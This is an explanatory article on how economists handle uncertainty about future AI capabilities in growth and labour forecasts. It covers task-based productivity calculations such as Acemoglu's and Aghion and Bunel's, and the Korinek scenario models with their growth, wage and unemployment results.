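# How economists model uncertainty about whether AI capabilities will materialise

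## What it means for AI capability to be uncertain

Any forecast of what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to growth, wages or employment rests on an assumption, often unstated, about what AI systems will be able to do in the years it covers. Some economists work out what would follow if firms widely used the systems that exist now. Others suppose that machines will come to do every kind of work that people do, and ask what the economy would look like then. Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Different assumptions about capability account for at least part of that spread.

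Capability here means what an AI system can do at a stated cost and reliability, whether or not anyone uses it. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed the statement behind Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). AP quotes it as saying that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this "could" bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution. The first claim is about capability, and the second is about what an economy does with that capability. A forecaster can be confident about either one while knowing very little about the other.

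### Capability, adoption and effect

Forecasts of AI's economic impact tend to merge three questions: what AI will be able to do, how widely firms and households will adopt it, and how that use will affect output and work. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) calls such forecasts "unavoidably" joint forecasts of capability and diffusion. Merging the questions makes compatible forecasts appear to conflict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do essentially all human cognitive work) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, because the researcher is dating the first system with the capability, probably inside the company that built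 it, while the economist is dating a change in national statistics.

The length of the gap between those dates is also uncertain. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues contrast this with the two months ChatGPT took to reach 100 million users, though the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because opening an account is a minimal form of adoption. Medicine looks closer to the manufacturing case. For systems that already match human diagnosis in research settings, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the further wait at three to five years, because regulators must approve them, hospitals must fit them in and doctors must learn to use them.

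How widely people use AI is also a separate uncertainty from what AI does to their jobs. When the British government's foresight team first wrote scenarios for AI in 2030, it treated job losses as part of adoption. After reviewers' comments, it separated the two in the revised set, Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), to avoid confusing them. In two of the new scenarios, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks by 2030. In one, people stay involved in most tasks, employers create many new roles and the economy booms. In the other, firms push people out of most tasks and displacement is widespread. Because capability is the same in both, a finance ministry could not use a forecast of capability alone, however good, to work out which to expect.

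### How capability can fall short

"Success" and "failure" are too coarse for most economic purposes. When Karger and colleagues described future AI systems to survey respondents, they counted a capability as achieved only if a system could deliver it as cheaply and reliably as humans do today. A technology can fail this demanding test in several ways.

AI capability could stop improving. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, treat such a plateau as plausible. They say it could result from diminishing returns to larger training runs, shortages of computing power, a fall in investment or a lack of new algorithms. Bengio and colleagues, who reprint the scenarios in brief, compare a plateau to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. How capable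 AI would be at a plateau depends on when progress stops. The OECD analysis uses information up to October 2025, and a halt today would leave considerably stronger systems than a halt then.

The capability can also arrive late. Over a ten-year horizon, a long delay looks the same as a permanent plateau because neither produces any gains in that time. Over forty years they are very different, because a delay only postpones the gains that a plateau would rule out. During a slowdown, it is hard to tell which one is under way.

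AI capabilities may also materialise only in part. Researchers call current abilities "jagged" because systems excel at some hard tasks and fail at easier ones. Hobbs and colleagues work out variants in which AI is strong at digital work but weak in the physical world, or competent but unable to retain what it learns. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, scarce tasks hold back output. In the extreme case, a firm needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. If AI then takes on half the hours of work at no cost and people must still do the other half, output per hour worked can at most double, however well AI does its share.

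Poor reliability is harder to see from outside, because a demonstration needs only one success. If a system gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, its errors are independent and it cannot fix them, it will finish a fifty-step job without a mistake only about 60% of the time. The length of task a system can handle also depends heavily on the success rate required. In the 2025 results that Bengio and colleagues report, the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks that take about 25 minutes. The Government Office for Science reports that the task length for a 50% success rate had reached 12 hours by February 2026, up from about four minutes in March 2024. Few employers would hand over tasks that a system fails half the time without someone to check the work.

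The last shortfall is cost. Many current models give better answers when their operators let them use more computing power on each question, so the same model can pass a test at a high price per answer and fail it at a low one. A claim about capability is therefore of little use to an economist unless it includes a price. A firm can also partly make up for low reliability by running a system several times or paying a person to review the output, but each addition reduces what the firm saves by using the system.

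An AI system can also fail commercially, meaning that the technology works but earns its maker too little. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though, as Bengio and colleagues note, its technical gains were in line with those expected from its scale. A developer can also build what it intended and still lose the profit to rivals who sell something nearly as good for less. That hurts its investors but benefits its customers. Such losses are not evidence that the capability failed to materialise, and national output may still rise.

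Commercial failure and a technical plateau are not independent. The computing power behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and companies may cut their spending on it if revenue disappoints. Bengio and colleagues see this as a potential limit on capability. A forecaster who multiplies separate probabilities for commercial failure and a technical plateau will therefore understate the chance of both.

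### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A capability scenario is a description of what AI can do by a given date. A forecast made on the supposition that one such scenario comes true is a conditional forecast. An unconditional forecast is all-things-considered: it allows for every scenario and for how likely each one is. If g is the growth rate, S₁ to Sₙ are the scenarios and p₁ to pₙ their probabilities, the expected value of growth is

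E[g] = p₁ × E[g | S₁] + p₂ × E[g | S₂] + … + pₙ × E[g | Sₙ]

where E[g | S₁] stands for expected growth given scenario S₁. The formula holds only if the scenarios do not overlap and between them cover every possibility, so that the probabilities sum to one. Many published scenarios do not meet this condition. Government Office for Science states that its five are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will contain elements of each, which is sensible for a planning exercise but means that nobody can put weights on them and add up.

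Suppose there is a 20% chance that very capable AI arrives and the economy grows at 10% a year, and an 80% chance that it does not arrive and the economy grows at 2%. Expected growth is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6%, but the economy does not grow at that rate in either case. A treasury that plans for 3.6% growth will overestimate growth by 1.6 points if the AI does not arrive and underestimate it by 6.4 points if it does.

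The average growth rate also understates the expected size of the economy, because growth compounds. After 25 years, an economy growing at 10% is about 10.8 times its original size, and one growing at 2% is about 1.6 times. Weighted by their probabilities, these give an expected size of roughly 3.5 times the original, whereas steady growth at the average rate of 3.6% would give only 2.4 times. The average rate hides that most of the expected gain comes from the unlikely case of 10% growth.

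The median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to be above or below, is 2% in this example, which is also the most likely case. With more scenarios, the most likely case, the median and the mean can all differ. If growth has a 40% chance of being 2%, a 35% chance of being 4% and a 25% chance of being 10%, the most likely case is 2%, the median is 4% and the mean is 4.7%. Which measure to use depends on the decision. Someone who must pick the scenario with the best chance of coming true needs the most likely case. The median suits an even bet on whether growth will be above or below some level. The mean is right where gains and losses add up, as they roughly do for an investor with many small stakes. A pension fund that one bad outcome could ruin needs the whole distribution rather than any single measure.

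These differences matter when reading surveys, which usually report medians. In the two-outcome example, a forecaster could raise the probability of 10% growth from 20% to 45% and the median would stay at 2%, while the mean rose to 5.6%. A forecaster whose median is close to the historical trend may therefore still believe strongly that something dramatic might happen. The formula above also fails for medians, because weighting the median forecast for each scenario by its probability does not generally give the unconditional median. Surveys must also combine forecasts from different people, and the choice of average matters there too. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave the survey's fastest scenario a mean probability of 14.0% and a median probability of 10.0%.

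### Five treatments of the problem

Economists have dealt with uncertain capability in five main ways, and the simplest is to assume it stays near what AI has already demonstrated. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) sets out fourteen forecasts with their assumptions, and the best-known one that takes this approach is by Daron Acemoglu of MIT. He uses a task-based model, in which the economy's output comes from many tasks, each done by people or machines. He estimates how many tasks current AI can profitably take over and how much that saves. From this he forecasts that total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, will rise by no more than 0.71% over ten years.

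Other economists assume that the capabilities will arrive. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh also model work as a set of tasks, but in their model machines master steadily more complex tasks until there are none that only people can do. In their scenario with full automation within 20 years, growth reaches about 18% a year. Both this figure and Acemoglu's are conditional forecasts, though readers often take them for unconditional predictions. Acemoglu signed the July 2026 statement and Korinek helped to organise it, so the gap between their figures is a poor guide to how much their expectations differ.

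A third approach describes several scenarios without estimating how likely each is. Hobbs and colleagues use four, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and they assign no probabilities because they judge the future course of AI too uncertain. The Government Office for Science justifies this in principle by distinguishing risk, where the odds can be calculated, from deep uncertainty, where even the range of possibilities is unknown and more data will not settle the matter. The method works well for finding policies that hold up in every scenario. It helps much less when a policy is good in one scenario and costly in another, as is usual with budgets, and readers may then treat the four scenarios as equally likely.

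Weighting the scenarios by probability removes that ambiguity. Karger and colleagues asked each respondent for the probability of each of three capability scenarios and for both conditional and unconditional economic forecasts. Critics can object that these probabilities are judgements with no record of past cases to support them. One defence is that decisions imply weights anyway. AI Frontiers argues that each policy decision places "an implicit wager" on one future or another, and a stated probability at least lets others argue with it. This defence seems right for anyone who has to commit money, but less so for someone drawing up contingency plans.

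Unlike the first four approaches, the fifth lets decision-makers learn as they go. They start with probabilities, act, watch what AI turns out to do, and revise both their beliefs and their plans. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model that links spending on AI to automation and growth, includes this approach as an option. An imaginary planner considers several paths that automation might follow as computing power grows. The paths all look the same at first, but some later level off. The planner rules out paths as evidence contradicts them and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

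When firms can learn more about AI before committing to it, two firms that expect the same average capability may be right to act differently if one is less certain than the other. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. If average expected capability stays the same, greater uncertainty does not change the value of deploying now but raises the value of piloting and of waiting. This gain comes from what economists call option value. A firm that has kept its decision open can go ahead if the technology turns out well and hold back if it does not.

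## Growth calculations based on what AI can already do

The lowest forecasts of AI's effect on growth come from a short multiplication. An economist estimates what share of the economy's tasks AI can do or speed up, what share of those tasks firms would profit from handing over, and how much each one then saves:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those profitable to automate × cost saving per task

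Economists call the first term exposure and weight each task by its value in GDP. The last term combines the percentage cut in labour cost with labour's share of the task's total cost.

Suppose an economy spends $100 on all its tasks and AI affects $4.60 worth of them. Labour makes up 57% of the cost of those tasks, or $2.62, and AI cuts that by 27%, or $0.71. The economy can now produce the same output for $0.71 less, so total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 0.71%. These numbers come from the 2024 draft of Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), and most later estimates of this kind either reuse its inputs or dispute them.

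### When the multiplication is valid

To get from single tasks to the whole economy, these calculations use a 1978 theorem by the economist Charles Hulten. Under this theorem, when the cost of a task falls slightly, aggregate productivity rises by the percentage fall in cost times the task's share of output. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out that this holds for any efficient economy with constant returns to scale (where doubling every input doubles output), but only as an approximation for small changes.

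Efficiency matters because the theorem assumes that a worker who leaves one task is worth just as much in the next. If a dominant firm keeps its output too low, moving workers into or out of that firm changes national output even without any productivity gain, and the simple sum does not include that change.

The size of the cost savings matters because large savings change how much the economy spends on each task. Suppose AI cuts the cost of tasks that make up 10% of spending. A 5% cut raises productivity by about 0.5%, almost regardless of the elasticity of substitution. A 90% cut raises it by about 10% when the elasticity is zero, 26% when it is 1 and 90% when it is 2. With a low elasticity, the cheaper tasks shrink as a share of spending, so further savings on them raise productivity less.

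The approximation is accurate enough for gains of a few per cent. In the middle scenario of the three that Korinek and colleagues build, it gives a TFP gain of 3.2%, compared with 2.9% from the exact solution. Errors of that size cannot explain why economists who use the approximation get estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

More seriously, the formula covers only tasks the economy already performs. It leaves out new products and any speed-up in research, which could raise growth for much longer than a one-off saving. Leaving out faster research may not matter much over a decade. Even in their most extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues find that it adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, because physical tasks still hold research back and new ideas take decades to build up. They regard this estimate as a likely lower bound, since their model omits some of the ways research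 and automation reinforce each other.

### Acemoglu's inputs

The exposed share, about 20%, comes from ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. The profitable share comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. Svanberg and colleagues found that, at current costs, American firms would profit from using it in only 23% of the tasks where it could help. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of all tasks.

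Acemoglu estimated the saving at 27% by averaging the results of two experiments with generative AI. One found a 40% gain for analysts, and the other found a 14% gain for customer service staff in their first month with an AI assistant. Aghion and Bunel (2024) note in *AI and Growth* that he left out a third experiment, which found a 55.8% gain for programmers, because he thought its task was too narrowly defined.

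The 27% saving applies only to labour costs. Labour makes up 57% of a task's total cost, so the total falls by about 15.4%, and 4.6% of 15.4% is the 0.71% in the example. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from Acemoglu's university, lists the labour share as 53.5%, which lowers the total saving to 14.4% and the TFP gain to 0.66%. Either way, AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth. GDP rises somewhat more than TFP because firms invest more when production gets cheaper.

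Acemoglu then argues that even 0.71% is too high. Most of the early experiments looked at easy-to-learn tasks, which have a clear goal and a simple measure of success. He expects AI to save less on hard-to-learn tasks, such as treating a patient with several illnesses, where the right decision depends on context. Allowing for this, he puts the ten-year gain below 0.53%, about a quarter lower. The gain would fall by that much if, for example, half the affected tasks were hard to learn and AI saved half as much on them.

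### A tenfold gap from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel use the same formula and get 0.68 percentage points a year, or 6.8% over the decade. The November 2026 version of the MIT Stone Center calculator lists both sets of inputs. Aghion and Bunel use 60% for the share of tasks exposed to AI, compared with Acemoglu's 20%, 50% for the share of those that are profitable, compared with 23%, and 40% for labour savings, compared with 27%. Each difference is moderate, but multiplied together (3.0 × 2.2 × 1.5), with a slightly higher labour share, they make the estimate about ten times Acemoglu's. On a log scale, exposure accounts for nearly half of the gap and profitability for a third.

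The difference in exposure comes mostly from how it was measured and has little to do with how good AI is. The 60% comes from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues that rated the abilities each job requires, whereas two studies that rated tasks directly found 18.5% and 19.9%. Raising exposure to 60% looks like the weakest of the three changes, since a job can draw on abilities that AI also has without containing many tasks that AI makes cheaper. If exposure goes back to 20% and the other inputs stay the same, Aghion and Bunel's estimate drops to 0.23 points a year.

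Aghion and Bunel's figure for profitability is easier to defend. Using 23% for the whole decade amounts to assuming that AI gets no cheaper to run. They instead use an estimate that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which on Svanberg and colleagues' projections raises the profitable share to about 50% within ten years. If costs halved every year, it would reach about 80%. Both papers still extrapolate from computer vision to AI in general, so their profitable shares may be too high or too low.

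For savings, they include the programming experiment and use a later result from the customer service study. Staff in that study gained 14% in the first month but about 25% after using the assistant for longer. The three gains then average about 40%.

The 0.68 that Aghion and Bunel call their median is the product of their preferred inputs, not the middle of a probability distribution. Their full range, from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, comes from setting every input at its lowest or highest value, so it doesn't show how likely the values in between are. They also use a second method, without the formula. If AI matches the American digital boom of the late 1990s, it adds about 0.8 points a year, and if it matches electricity in 1920s Europe, it adds 1.3. This method replaces an estimate of what AI can do with the assumption that it will raise growth as much as those technologies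 did.

*Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), an OECD paper, uses a variant of this method and estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) reduces the OECD method to a single multiplication. If about 30% of tasks are exposed to AI, 20% of those are automated over ten years, and automation saves 30% on each, the gain is 0.18 percentage points a year. The full OECD model also includes savings passed along supply chains, as when cheaper legal work lowers costs for every firm that buys it. These savings are partly offset because sectors where productivity grows slowly take up a larger part of the economy.

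The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, treats 40% of GDP as exposed to AI and keeps the 23% figure. According to Cunningham's summary, it assumes that labour savings will rise from about 25% now to 40% over the coming decades. It projects that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035, adding at most 0.2 percentage points to growth in any one year, and by 3.7% by 2075.

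### Where capability enters

All three terms depend on AI capability, exposure most directly. Bontadini and colleagues explain that Eloundou and colleagues used two tests of exposure. A task is directly exposed if a language model can at least halve the time it takes. The broader test also counts a task if developers could build software on top of the model that would achieve this without loss of quality. Acemoglu and the OECD authors use both measures but emphasise the broader one.

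The ratings therefore allow for some progress in the software around the model, but not in the model itself, which stays roughly as it was in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Some later studies have also used older systems. Cunningham reports, for example, that economists at the European Central Bank had GPT-4 rate 16,937 tasks for their own version of the calculation. Such ratings don't reflect the rapid growth since early 2024 in the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete.

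A model's capability affects both whether automating a task is profitable and how much it saves, because a more reliable model needs less checking. A firm that automates a task as soon as it becomes profitable gains almost nothing at first, because the machine and the worker cost about the same. The gain grows later if the machine keeps getting cheaper or better and wages do not fall. An experiment that compares workers with and without today's tool measures the gain at one point in time.

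Newer data on savings can change the growth estimate substantially. adhikars11 (2026), in *AI Economics*, compares Acemoglu's estimate with one from Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. Anthropic uses the same accounting framework but draws on records of how people use Claude, and gets 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year. People presumably bring Claude the tasks they expect it to speed up, so Anthropic's figures may be too high for the economy as a whole. Experiments on AI tools from several years ago probably give figures that are too low.

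### What higher inputs would do

The table below illustrates how the result changes with the inputs. It is not a forecast. The first row uses Acemoglu's values, and labour's share of cost is 57% in every row.

| Tasks exposed | Profitable share | Labour-cost saving | TFP gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| 50% | 23% | 27% | 1.8% | 0.18 |
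| 20% | 50% | 27% | 1.5% | 0.15 |
| 20% | 23% | 50% | 1.3% | 0.13 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 7.1% | 0.69 |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 24% | 2.2 |

Raising any one input to 50% leaves the gain below 2% for the decade, but raising all three multiplies the gain by ten. The last row is much less reliable than the others, because Hulten's approximation is less accurate for savings that large, and 75% exposure would probably have to include a fair amount of physical work.

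Better AI would tend to raise all three inputs together, though not at the same rate. As AI takes on harder tasks, the newest ones may save less than earlier ones, which would hold down the average saving. Because high values still tend to occur together, filling in the formula with a best guess for each input, such as its average, understates the expected gain. Suppose the first row and the 50% row are equally likely. The expected gain is then halfway between 0.7% and 7.1%, or 3.9%. Averaging each input first and then multiplying gives only 2.8%.

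The formula can produce large estimates as well as small ones. The MIT Stone Center calculator also includes the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, which assume different paths for AI up to 2030. Depending on the scenario, AI adds 0.12, 0.51 or 2.10 percentage points to annual TFP growth.

### Is it reasonable to hold capability fixed?

Starting from demonstrated abilities lets other researchers check each input against a study and replace it when a better one appears, which is harder to do with a supposition about AGI. The approach is also easier to defend over short horizons. The IMF economists who applied Acemoglu's inputs to Europe looked only five years ahead because, as Cunningham reports, they did not think the framework could capture long-term transformation. The same concern makes the Penn Wharton projection to 2075 much harder to defend.

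Slow adoption also supports caution. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI use is growing quickly but that most firms still use it lightly or not at all. Its effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far.

Acemoglu's estimated gain is low even though he assumes that, within the decade, firms will automate every exposed task they would profit from automating. He puts these at 23% of exposed tasks. Slower adoption would make the gain smaller still, but it does not affect whether AI capabilities will stay at the same level.

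Holding an input fixed for ten years is also a forecast that whatever AI learns to do in that time will not matter much to the result. Cunningham makes a similar criticism of economists more generally. It applies especially to the words "no more than" in Acemoglu's original estimate, because a ceiling calculated from 2023 ratings limits only what 2023 systems could add, and better systems could exceed it. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the broader objection that Acemoglu's paper claims to assess AI's macroeconomic effects as a whole after setting aside the channels likely to matter most.

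Acemoglu has since told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that truly huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", which he doubts is near. In an October 2026 exchange collected by Gans (2026) in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, he wrote that current models have "impressive capabilities", but he suspects that they are brittle and will malfunction more as people demand more of them. This position is coherent, but the early experiments cannot establish it. It also barely addresses the wide range of possible systems between those of 2023 and AGI. In the table's 50% row, AI leaves half of all tasks untouched, and the gain is still ten times his.

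The main estimates have changed little since 2024. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg in June 2026 that he still expects a TFP gain of about 0.55% over a decade, with around 5% of tasks automated and GDP 1% to 1.5% higher. In *Ignore the doomsayers*, Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel repeat the 0.68 median but call it a lower bound, because it omits AI's effect on the production of ideas. The OECD range, however, has risen. The Japanese economics blog himaginary (2025), in *奇跡か伝説か?*, quotes the abstract of a later version of the paper, which puts the contribution to TFP growth at 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year.

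Some economists expect only moderate growth without assuming that AI stops improving. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in capabilities is already under way but think it will take a long time to show up in GDP. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4% to 5% a year as a more reasonable baseline. If American growth without AI would be around 2%, as Korinek and colleagues assume, this baseline implies that AI adds two to three percentage points a year. Acemoglu's GDP estimate works out at 0.1 to 0.15 percentage points a year.

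## Scenario models that take future capability as given

In a scenario model, AI capability rises along a path that the modeller chooses in advance. At each date, firms give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever costs less. Output depends on how much of each task firms complete, and wages depend on how scarce workers are in the tasks that still need them. In some models, displaced workers must also search for new jobs, so falling demand for their old work can cause unemployment. The results are forecasts conditional on the chosen path, and two models that assume equally capable AI can still produce very different growth rates.

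### Tasks ranked by difficulty

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity. They prefer to measure complexity by the computing power a machine needs to do the task. Adding up numbers in a spreadsheet takes very little computing power, while walking over uneven ground takes a great deal, even though people find it effortless.

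Korinek and Suh assume that, at any given time, machines can do every task up to a certain level of complexity. This automation frontier rises exponentially, as computing power has. A worker and a unit of capital do tasks below the frontier equally well, but only people can do tasks above it. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, so tasks in short supply limit output.

The frontier rises steadily in every scenario. The scenarios differ in the distribution of task complexity, as *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains in its summary of the model. Assuming that AI succeeds therefore partly means assuming something about how hard human work is. In the business-as-usual scenario, complexity has no upper limit, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1% a year but never reaches zero. In the baseline AGI scenario, human work has a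 maximum complexity, which machines reach in 20 years. In the aggressive scenario, they reach it in five. Korinek and Suh took these two timelines from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

### Why growth reaches 18% and wages collapse

As long as some tasks need people, adding machines brings diminishing returns. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, machines can initially do 61% of tasks, and one more unit of capital adds about 0.16 units of output a year. Once machines can do every task, another unit adds 0.5, however much capital the economy already has, because a new machine can do whichever task is short of workers.

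Owners lose 0.1 of that to depreciation and still earn 40% a year, so households save heavily. A standard rule gives the rate at which they let their consumption grow, and in the long run output grows at the same rate:

growth = (output per unit of capital − depreciation − discount rate) ÷ 2 = (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.18

The discount rate measures households' impatience, and the 2 measures how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. To keep growth at 18%, households have to save 56% of output. The growth rate is sensitive to the assumed productivity of capital. If a unit of capital produced 0.3 a year instead of 0.5, the same AGI would bring growth of 8%.

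The wage falls by almost two-thirds, from about 1.4 to 0.5 in the model's units, because no firm will pay a worker more than it costs to rent a machine that does the same job. The wage then stays at 0.5 while output keeps growing, unless technology improves in some other way.

Wages fall before full automation. As machines take over more tasks, workers crowd into the ones that only people can do, and past a certain point this lowers wages by more than higher productivity raises them. Wages are lowest when so few of those tasks remain that some workers must compete with machines for other work. With the starting stock of capital, that would happen once machines could do 82% of tasks. Firms add capital as automation proceeds, which delays the collapse in wages, but in the five-year scenario it still comes after about three years.

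If human-only tasks never run out, the outcome depends on how quickly they become rarer. In the business-as-usual scenario, output and wages both grow by about 2% a year, twice the rate at which human-only tasks disappear. On Korinek and Suh's parameters, faster automation raises long-run wage growth until these tasks are disappearing at 9% a year. Beyond that point, the economy cannot build capital fast enough to keep up, and wage growth slows. If the rate exceeds 18% a year, wages collapse even though some work always remains that only people can do.

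A fourth scenario combines a burst of automation with a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate. Wages collapse early, then start rising again around the ninth year, when there is enough capital to make labour scarce. Tasks that AI cannot do can therefore protect wages in the long run without preventing a collapse during the transition.

Korinek and Suh also try two changes that affect growth in opposite directions. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, growth eventually stops even with full automation, and wages end up equal to the return on capital. If machines can also do research, technology improves faster and raises both output and wages. With enough automation, output in this version goes to infinity in finite time, which is better read as a sign that the model no longer describes an economy.

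### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues published a model, written for the Anthropic Institute, that covers a much shorter period and less dramatic AI. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which make up 62% of American employment.

Three inputs determine the productivity gain: the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, the share of that work for which people use it, and the gain each time they do. Unlike Acemoglu's formula, these inputs separate capability from adoption. Every scenario starts from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14% of tasks and people used it for 10% of that work. Other inputs set how often AI replaces a worker instead of helping one, how many new tasks appear for people, and how hard it is to change occupation.

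| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
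| GDP growth over the latest year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the model's extreme scenario, unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 17.9%, partly because pay in cognitive jobs falls too slowly to keep everyone employed. Workers also need time to change occupations, so a software engineer who loses a job cannot become an electrician at once. If AI's capabilities were the same but pay adjusted immediately, cognitive unemployment would be 2.6%, but cognitive wages would be 42% lower than without AI. If pay instead adjusted very slowly, cognitive unemployment would reach 24% and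 cognitive wages would end up slightly higher than without AI.

In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI. Nearly all the extra GDP goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income to its no-AI level and leave everyone else more than 20% better off. They add that transfers on that scale in response to technological change have no precedent.

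The 34% wage rise outside cognitive work depends on the model leaving out rapid progress in robotics. Without it, displaced office workers can move into physical and personal work that machines can't do. If capable robots could do those jobs too, wages could move closer to the collapse in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 mainly because they leave out robotics.

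The three scenarios also change capability and adoption together, which makes it hard to see how much each contributes. The approximate formula for the productivity gain helps here. With labour earning 60% of income, and with gains expressed in logarithms as the model does, it gives:

modest: 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.7%
extreme: 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 14.4%

If capability followed the extreme path but people used AI for only 20% of the work it could affect, the gain would be 4.8%, much closer to the substantial scenario's 3.2% than to 14.4%.

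The supply of capital also matters, so knowing exactly how capable AI will be in 2030 would not be enough to tell whether it will raise or lower the average wage. In the extreme scenario, firms need 56% more capital than they would without AI, much of it to do automated work. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises by 3% for each 1% rise in its rental price. If it rises by only 1% instead, the GDP gain falls from 32% to 21%, and the average wage is 9% lower than it would be without AI. If investors would supply any amount of capital at today's return, GDP would be 43% higher than without AI and the average wage 30% higher.

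### What the American public expects

To compare their scenarios with public opinion, Korinek and colleagues had the polling company Morning Consult survey 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Respondents predicted when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They also predicted how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would replace workers and how long displaced workers would need to find a new kind of job.

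The median respondent expects AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, which puts capability between the substantial and extreme scenarios. The median respondent also expects people to use AI for only 40% of what it can do, and about half of that use to replace workers. Opinions differ widely. Of the respondents, 39% expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40% think it never will.

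The survey did not ask for GDP forecasts. Korinek and colleagues converted the answers into model inputs and ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030. In the median result, GDP is 8.6% higher than without AI, which is close to the result in the substantial scenario. The middle half of results ranges from 3% to 19%. The median is close to the substantial scenario partly because the inputs that the survey did not cover keep their values from that scenario.

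The capability answers also depend heavily on the question. When the survey asked cognitive workers about their own jobs, the median answer was that AI would be able to do tasks taking up 27% of their hours by 2030, whereas the answers about the list of eight tasks imply 71% of cognitive work. The lower figure would put capability at about 17% of all tasks, below even the modest scenario. People may know their own jobs better than other people's, or they may be reluctant to see themselves as replaceable. The survey provides no way to separate these explanations.

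The spread of answers shows how many respondents hold each view, not how probable each outcome is. If a quarter of respondents hold views that imply a GDP gain above 19%, it does not follow that such a gain has a 25% chance of happening. Those respondents may each be very unsure, and they may share the same mistaken assumptions.

### How bottlenecks limit the gain

A simple calculation shows how far output can rise when AI does some tasks perfectly and others not at all. Suppose a share s of tasks becomes free, the people who did them move to the remaining tasks, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Output can then rise to at most

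1 ÷ (1 − s)²

times its original level. The limit is 1.56 times if a fifth of tasks become free and 4 times if half do.

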